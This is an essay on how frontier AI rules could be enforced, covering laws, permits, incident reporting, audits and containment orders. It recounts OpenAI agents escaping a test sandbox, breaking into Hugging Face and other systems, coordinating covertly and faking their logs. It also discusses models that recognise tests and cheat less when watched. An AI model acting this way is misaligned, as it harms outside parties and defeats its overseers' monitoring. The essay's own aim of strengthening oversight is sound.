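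The drawback is that neither law contains a standard for testing AI models, so a judge will have to decide what adequate containment would have been, and other developers won't know the answer until the case ends. OpenAI can argue that it is unfair to punish a company for failing to meet a standard that nobody had written. The state would reply that a company that warned for years about AI-powered cyberattacks should have known to monitor its own agents, even without a statute requiring it. The nuisance claim is also untested for software, although a California appeals court upheld one over lead paint in 2017. The case may never settle what SB 53 requires, so the dispute over risk tiers could remain open even if Bonta wins.

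The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations, as in the case of xAI's turbines. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $500 million if it instead counted each misled customer and there were 100,000 of them. The state has also asked for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

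Four non-profits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law, asking for court orders but no penalties. Their complaint somewhat supports Pusateri's point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but it does not rebut Bonta's allegations about what OpenAI knew and told the public.

### What can outside evaluators find out?

Much of the public evidence about the Hugging Face attack comes from a report by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. No law required OpenAI to give them access, so it could set the terms. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

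The report could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but it could not establish whether managers had ignored warnings, which is central to California's suit. Still, OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing an investigation it could have refused. If critics treat limited access as no better than none, the next company asked to allow an investigation may refuse.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how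 he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An AI company has good reasons to control sensitive information, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. But whatever OpenAI intended, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Evaluators rely on staff to tell them which records to ask for, as inspectors did at Theranos.

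California's whistleblower rules probably give little protection here, because SB 53 does not cover warnings to a private evaluator such as METR. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An employee who suspects METR is missing something important would be safer telling the state, but the state may have no one able to judge the information.

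### Models that stay inside the company

Many of the rules apply fully only when a developer releases a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased OpenAI model, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish a transparency report on that model. OpenAI applies its framework's risk assessments to released models and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

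Before release, California mainly receives a confidential summary of risks from internal use, which by default comes every three months, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page notes. An attack could begin and end between summaries, since the one on Hugging Face lasted less than three days.

The gap will matter more if companies keep their strongest models to themselves for longer. A company might do so for a good reason, such as believing a model is too dangerous to sell. But it could then use thousands of copies of that model for its own research while disclosing less than it would about a weaker model on the market. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office describes the models OpenAI is developing as "drastically more advanced" than those on sale.

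California, by contrast, requires a company to get a permit before testing a self-driving car on public roads. The comparison is imperfect because developers train many experimental models, most of them harmless, and a full report on each would overwhelm officials. A car on a closed track doesn't need a DMV permit either. OpenAI intended its sandbox to work like a closed track, but the agents got out and nobody at OpenAI noticed for days.

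### Which models are large enough to count?

SB 53 and the EU AI Act both use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Compute is convenient for this because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and no one has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and how the two relate changes as training methods improve.

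Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, which is California's threshold, would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. California's law would no longer cover a new model with the same abilities, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would barely cover it. A year later, a developer could train such a model below both thresholds without hiding anything or even wanting to avoid the rules.

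A smaller model can also learn from a larger one's answers and gain abilities that its own training compute doesn't reflect. Other models become more capable when they spend longer on each question, which uses compute after training. Developers can disagree in good faith about what belongs in the training total, such as whether to include compute used to create training data. They calculate the total themselves, and an outsider would need their internal records to check it.

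The laws partly address this problem. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, and California's Department of Technology may advise legislators to redefine which developers SB 53 covers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI writes that its older Preparedness Framework, unlike its framework for SB 53, does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The older framework is useful as long as OpenAI chooses to follow it, but SB 53 does not require the company to do so for models the act doesn't cover.

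### Late, thin and changing safety documents

OpenAI isn't the only developer whose safety documents have drawn criticism. The Midas Project has collected complaints about three others, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes:

| Developer | Criticism | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | Published its full framework six months late, then released a model that exceeded the framework's limit on lying | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
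| Google, February 2026 | Upgraded a product without publishing new risk evaluations | Evaluations of the older model still applied, and further tests showed it was safe |
| Anthropic, 2025–26 | Wrote a thinner framework for SB 53, then dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | It could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" |

xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation is weak, because a coding model may act with less supervision than a chatbot, so dishonesty could be more dangerous. But this was in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so xAI broke at most a voluntary commitment.

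Google may have let customers use a new model for seven days before publishing its safety document. On 12 February 2026 it upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this model since the upgrade, although Google said it still ran on the older one. The timing is suggestive, but Google has not confirmed the inference.

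Anthropic's changes appear to be lawful. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised specific safeguards, or a pause, when a model reached certain abilities. For SB 53 it wrote a separate document that, according to Gallagher, defines levels of risk without attaching binding measures to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed this document. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

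OpenAI now also has two documents, and its legal framework repeatedly uses phrases like "where appropriate". A reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that if every voluntary promise became enforceable, companies would promise less, and the stricter policies might disappear. The drawback is that the state may not be able to enforce the promises people have heard of. A company can also weaken its voluntary policy at any time without breaking the law, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

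### Releasing later in stricter places

A developer can also release a product late, or not at all, where the rules are stricter. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release an image-processing version of its Llama model in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to Europeans in February 2025, nearly 12 weeks after Americans got it. Both decisions were legal, and they are poor evidence of the AI Act's effects, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect and Meta's dispute was largely about using Europeans' personal data for training.

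A delay makes customers in the stricter place wait longer, but it also lets regulators there see what goes wrong elsewhere first, as cautious American states could with self-driving cars. Waiting helps with harms from local use, such as bad medical advice, but not with a model that can reach foreign computers while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government health database, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that other OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. Keeping OpenAI's products off the Australian and German markets would not have prevented either incident.

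## Which enforcement designs would carry over to frontier models?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running partly on a model that the company had not released. A regulator that examined models only at release would have been too late. Frontier models differ from cars and aircraft in other ways that affect enforcement:

- Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no recall can reach every copy.
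- Developers issue new versions within months, and sometimes within weeks.
- Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and few people outside them are qualified to inspect the work.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Some differences help the regulator. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once, and it can keep an exact copy for inspectors to test.

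### What the main proposals ask for

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether the American system for approving new drugs would suit frontier models. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a firm may take the next step. This works for drugs because officials can identify the product and the company, know most of what can go wrong, and can see the trials. Carpenter and Ezell thought frontier AI met these conditions poorly in 2024, but that new policies or changes in the industry could improve the fit. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, was more favourable and recommended several steps for governments to take before adopting such a system.

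The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends a lighter approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and government checks their claims. But it doesn't treat SB 53 as sufficient, and argues that California needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's chief executive wants to go much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five parts:

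- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later models until a waiting period had passed.
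- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This comes close to approval regulation, but as Amodei words it, the government has to step in to stop a model, whereas a drug company has to wait for permission.

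### Triggers based on capability

SB 53 relies on training compute, which is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. A trigger based on capability would track risk more closely, and developers already use such triggers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1, the level for models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The next level, CB-2, is for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2.

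Three weeks later, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. That may well be right, but Anthropic decided which weaknesses were disqualifying, much as Tesla decided that its software was level 2. A regulator would have to choose the tests and the pass mark before seeing the results.

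Carpenter and Ezell doubt that any single measure can capture the risk of such general systems. Other people can also change a model after its developer has tested it, by training it further or building software that gives it new tools. A capability trigger therefore works better as a second step. Training compute could determine which models a developer has to test, and the test results could determine which further duties apply. Compute would also help detect unreported training runs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that large runs need large data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power may notice them.

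The level of the trigger matters as much as its type. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential Anthropic draft that Politico obtained would set the bar for blocking a model at $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. These thresholds are defensible for a complete ban but far too high for milder orders, since agents can break into another company's servers without threatening harm on that scale. Officials would also have to prove a forecast, because the thresholds apply to harm a model might cause.

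### Staged permits and safety cases

A frontier model could need a separate permit for each of several stages, such as a large training run, internal testing and use, release to vetted customers, and general release. A permit for internal testing and use would have covered the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. Robotaxis and nuclear reactors already go through staged approval. California lets a robotaxi company remove the safety driver only after it has tested with one. The builder of a reactor needs one permit to construct it and another to run it, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats nuclear regulation as one model for regulating AI.

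Permits would also give developers a strong reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next approval. This should apply even more to AI developers, whose models go out of date within months. Fines give less reason to cooperate, because AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that rich technology firms can treat them as a budgeted expense. If a new model would add a fifth to a developer's annual revenue of $40 billion, each month of delay would cost the developer about $670 million in revenue, whereas the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

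The pace of releases is the main practical difficulty. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Three consecutive 60-day reviews would take 180 days, but these releases all came within ten weeks. Officials could review each new model fully and look only at the changes in later versions. That depends on developers describing the changes honestly, which Boeing did not do for the FAA with MCAS. It would be safer to run the same tests on every version, which might take days, and start a full review whenever the results changed sharply.

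Amodei's waiting period would add a stage of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a much stronger model to build the next one. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland supports the idea and would make the wait longer, but stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Although the wait would have a fixed end date, officials enforcing it would have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and they would need someone inside the company to see whether engineers had started using one early.

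The safety case format carries over fairly well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat analysis is sufficient. An inspector can ask for the evidence behind each claim, which is much harder to do with a general assurance that a model is safe.

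A clearly argued safety case can still rest on weak evidence, and there is no long record of accidents to check it against. Carpenter and Ezell recall that banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but nobody had tested for a large enough fall in house prices. Lifland opposes making permission to proceed depend on safety cases at present, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to measure, but it slows harmless research along with dangerous research. Regulators could reasonably require safety cases now to find the weak points in a developer's reasoning, without treating a good one as proof of safety.

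Regulators should be more reluctant to approve a model in return for a promise to test it later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, and often worked out their exact purpose. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier models can often recognise tests. Its team, which includes researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, built software that measures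 how well a model does this and how recognisable a particular test is. A regulator could use it to drop the tests that models spot most easily.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test. Its 2026 figures come from a different method, in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives these rates as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The 2026 figures suggest a rise, but 13% and 43% are not directly comparable because the first counts only suspicions that the model put into words.

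cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 43% of tests, the tests will show a rate of about 1.1%, a little over half the true figure. If it recognises 95% of them, they will show 0.1%.

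A small experiment shows how to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A regulator who saw only the runs with the line would see Fable 5.2 cheat about a fifth as often as it did without the line. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference.

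Volkswagen's defeat device also detected tests, but its engineers designed it to do so. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic wanted Fable 5.2 to behave better when someone was watching. Training can produce this behaviour by accident, because developers train models largely in artificial environments that resemble tests.

The comparison still holds for the regulator's main problem, which is that test results do not predict ordinary use. The legal definition of a defeat device addresses this by classifying a control by its effect, regardless of its maker's intent. A rule for models could likewise require developers to look for gaps between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, report them, and reduce them before release, whether or not anyone intended them.

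The Volkswagen comparison fails on blame and repair. Volkswagen's engineers could have deleted the software that detected emissions tests, but a developer whose AI model behaves differently under testing has no separate piece of code to remove. Training the model not to mention tests might stop the mentions without stopping it from recognizing tests. Penalizing developers for any gap between tested and deployed behavior would also punish those that look hardest for one. A developer that measures a large gap and conceals it is much closer to Volkswagen and deserves similar treatment.

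Recognising a test is harmless if the model then behaves as it would anywhere else, which is what Anthropic asks of its models. Awareness can also make behaviour worse, as when OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face for information about their test. The regulator should therefore measure how behaviour changes as well as how often models recognise tests. It can run the same task with and without signs of a test, then compare both results with a sample of ordinary use, which is the nearest equivalent to measuring a Passat's emissions on California roads.

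### Incident reports with a second source

Mandatory incident reporting is probably the easiest design to transfer, provided that an event triggers the report, not a degree of harm. Under NHTSA's order, one trigger is an airbag going off. An AI equivalent could require a report when a model gains access to someone else's computer without permission, leaves its test environment, or switches off or falsifies the monitoring of its work. A company can report such an event within five days, before anyone has worked out how dangerous it was.

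Early reports would also inform other developers. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

When a model harms an outsider, a regulator can check the developer's reporting against an independent source. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it, so a report from Hugging Face could have alerted a regulator if OpenAI had not filed one. A regulator could invite reports from victims, internet providers and data centre operators, and compare them with developers' reports. NHTSA uses police records and press coverage in a similar way, though less systematically.

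Incidents that stay inside a company are harder to check. If an agent sabotages its developer's research, no outsider will notice. Officials would have to rely on employees and the company's own records, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs. Developers would therefore need to store logs where the agents can't alter them, as California requires test cars to save sensor data in a form nobody can overwrite. Inspectors could then sample these logs at random to look for events the company had not reported.

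Amodei proposes that companies disclose serious incidents publicly and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. The state could publish a short, fixed set of facts immediately, such as the date, the model and the type of event, and withhold the description of any security flaw until it is repaired. Tesla withholds the narrative of nearly every crash, which is a good reason not to let companies decide what to withhold.

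### Auditors the developer does not choose

The Gujarat trial changed who chose and paid the auditors, and had engineers repeat some of the auditors' readings. These repeat checks could work even better for AI models than they did for factories. Smoke from a chimney varies from week to week, but a developer can save the exact version of a model that an auditor tested. A second team can then run the same test thousands of times to see whether the first result was plausible. Repeat tests can check only the parts of an audit that can be measured.

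Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. AI regulators have nothing comparable, though they also have far fewer companies to watch. Ten full-time evaluators at each of six developers would be 60 people. Finding 60 people with the right skills is difficult because developers also want to hire them, but it is a much smaller task than the comparison with banking implies.

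Keeping auditors independent may be harder than finding enough of them. *Trust but Verify* illustrates how small the field is. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, and the state needs people who understand the industry, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient. Banning auditors from joining developers for a year or two after an audit would reduce this conflict but deter some good candidates.

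Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. In September, Amodei compared such monitoring to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. This is a good objection to relying on developers to invite evaluators. OpenAI, for example, could limit what METR and Redwood Research investigated.

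The objection is weaker against Amodei's November outline, which would make access compulsory for every frontier developer and give the government power to block models. For the arrangement to work like bank supervision, the law would also have to let evaluators report to the regulator without the company's consent and bar the company from dismissing them.

### A targeted restriction on escaping agents

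California's order against Waymo banned its driverless cars from freeways but let the rest of the service continue. A similar order for an AI model could limit its access to the internet, passwords or tools, how many copies can work together, or who may use it. Developers already make distinctions like these. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, but Anthropic offers the more restricted Fable to everyone and Mythos only to approved organisations for work in cybersecurity or biology.

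Suppose that a developer is running a hacking test with 1,000 agents when a hosting company reports that some of them have broken into its servers. Customers are using an earlier version of the same model for ordinary work. Shutting down the developer would be excessive, and a ban on releasing the new version would do nothing about agents that are already loose. A useful order would have several parts:

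| Order to the developer | What officials need to know | How they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect all tests of the model from the internet | Which versions share its training, and where each one runs | Network records from the data centre |
| Cancel every password and key the agents could have reached | Which systems they entered | Ask the owners of those systems |
| Limit how many agents may work together | How many took part, and how they communicated | Computing records, which show how many copies are running |
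| Preserve the logs and an exact copy of the model | Which records exist, and whether agents could alter them | Take a copy on the first day |
| Require human approval for risky actions in customers' use | Whether the earlier version attempts the same thing | Rerun the test on it in a sealed environment |

Officials could issue the first four orders without knowing why the agents broke out, but they would need to know the cause before issuing the fifth. If the cause was a faulty barrier in one test environment, customers may be in no danger, but if the model tends to break into systems whenever this helps it finish a task, it could do the same on a customer's network.

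Everything in the order is also fairly easy to verify. It is possible to check whether a machine is connected to the internet, whereas an instruction to "prevent hacking" would leave the developer to decide whether it had complied. The order should name every model from the same training run, or the developer could continue the test with a slightly different version.

The DMV acted six days after Waymo's first freeway incident in November. OpenAI's agents finished their attack in less than three days, so an AI regulator would sometimes have to act within hours and hear the developer's side afterwards. To limit that power, the law could make an emergency order expire after, say, 14 days unless officials publish their reasons and hold a hearing.

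The order also needs a condition for ending it, which was the weakest part of the Waymo order. Waymo's cars might have to meet about 3,000 closures without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. That standard would be too lax for agents in a sealed environment. If each test ran 1,000 agents and each agent had a one-in-1,000 chance of attempting to escape, the chance of at least one attempt per test would be 63%. Getting that below 1% would require a rate under about one in 100,000, and showing this would take roughly 300,000 runs without an escape attempt.

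Even this calculation assumes that the agents act independently and don't recognise the sealed environment as a test. The first assumption is doubtful because OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board. The regulator would be wiser to rely more on the barriers. The developer could reconnect its tests after an outside team had tried and failed to get through two separate layers of protection and an alarm had reliably stopped the agents during drills.

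Such a restriction also has a drawback for safety. Developers run hacking tests to find out how dangerous their models are, so a long ban would leave everyone knowing less about those dangers. The order should therefore allow the tests to continue in a facility with no outside connection.

### Full withdrawal

Withdrawal works well for a model that stays on its developer's servers. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company did not have to find millions of products in people's homes. Customers can often go back to an earlier version, which makes withdrawal less disruptive and should make officials more willing to order it. Withdrawal also suits a developer that has misled the regulator, as Cruise did.

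Withdrawing a model doesn't work once its weights are public. A regulator could order the developer and the main hosting sites to stop distributing them, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using and modifying it. The case for requiring permission in advance is therefore much stronger for publishing weights than for offering a model online. Officials could let a developer start with an online service and publish the weights later if several months of use had revealed no serious danger.

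A model can do damage if someone steals it, even if its developer has decided not to release it. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug, by contrast, can sit on a shelf with little risk that someone will seize it and use it for something else. Security requirements for models therefore have to apply before release, as soon as training produces a dangerous model.

### Would permits protect the public or the largest companies?

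Critics have long suspected that AI companies ask for regulation to keep out competitors. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that large firms can hire lawyers and survive a delayed launch, but start-ups, universities and open-source developers can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

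Permit requirements favor large firms, but how much depends on the design. A requirement that starts at a very high level of compute or capability would exempt most start-ups and universities. The burden would fall on new companies that are about to overtake the leaders, and the state could pay for their tests with a levy on all developers based on revenue. Incumbents would pay more under this levy, so their willingness to accept it would also be a fair test of whether they sincerely support permits.

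Capture can also mean that the regulator goes easy on the companies it supervises, and having more than one enforcer helps when that happens. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, with liability for harm left intact. If a federal agency became too lenient with developers, a state attorney general or an injured person could still sue.

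*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also warns that delaying a model could slow progress across the economy, including in medicine and defence against cyberattacks. During a month's delay, people can keep using the previous model, so they lose only what the new one does better. That loss may still be large if capabilities are advancing quickly.

### Secret standards and legal limits

The events of June 2026 gave critics of approval requirements a better argument. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knows what a company must do to win approval. The Cato Institute makes the same complaint about models that the government held back and later allowed.

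Amodei's answer is a well-defined administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather give this power to the government than trust the companies. Both can be right, because although a law can't remove judgement from the decision, it can require officials to publish the criteria in advance, decide by a deadline, give reasons, and face an appeal. Officials could withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. California's DMV relies heavily on judgement, but it already publishes what a safety case must contain.

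According to Mark and Scher, American law would allow such a regime, but Congress would have to create it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency takes control of a matter of great economic or political importance, so an agency could not stretch an old statute to cover AI licensing.

Free speech is a less certain obstacle. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export certain encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, who had written some, argued that this restricted his speech, and a district court agreed. On Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which instructs a machine rather than a reader, and the case left no binding precedent. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also expect licensing with proper procedural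 safeguards to survive even if courts treat a model as speech. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Mark and Scher consider administrative procedure the largest obstacle to approval regulation, because an agency may take longer to write a rule than developers take to replace the models it covers. Congress could put the lasting duties in the statute and let the agency update the list of tests quickly. Congress should also specify what rights developers have and when those rights begin, such as whether an approved model may stay on sale until a hearing. No court has tested this analysis. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, so a company's lawyers would probably be less optimistic about the government's chances.

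Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Congress could not override a veto without Republican votes, but Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.
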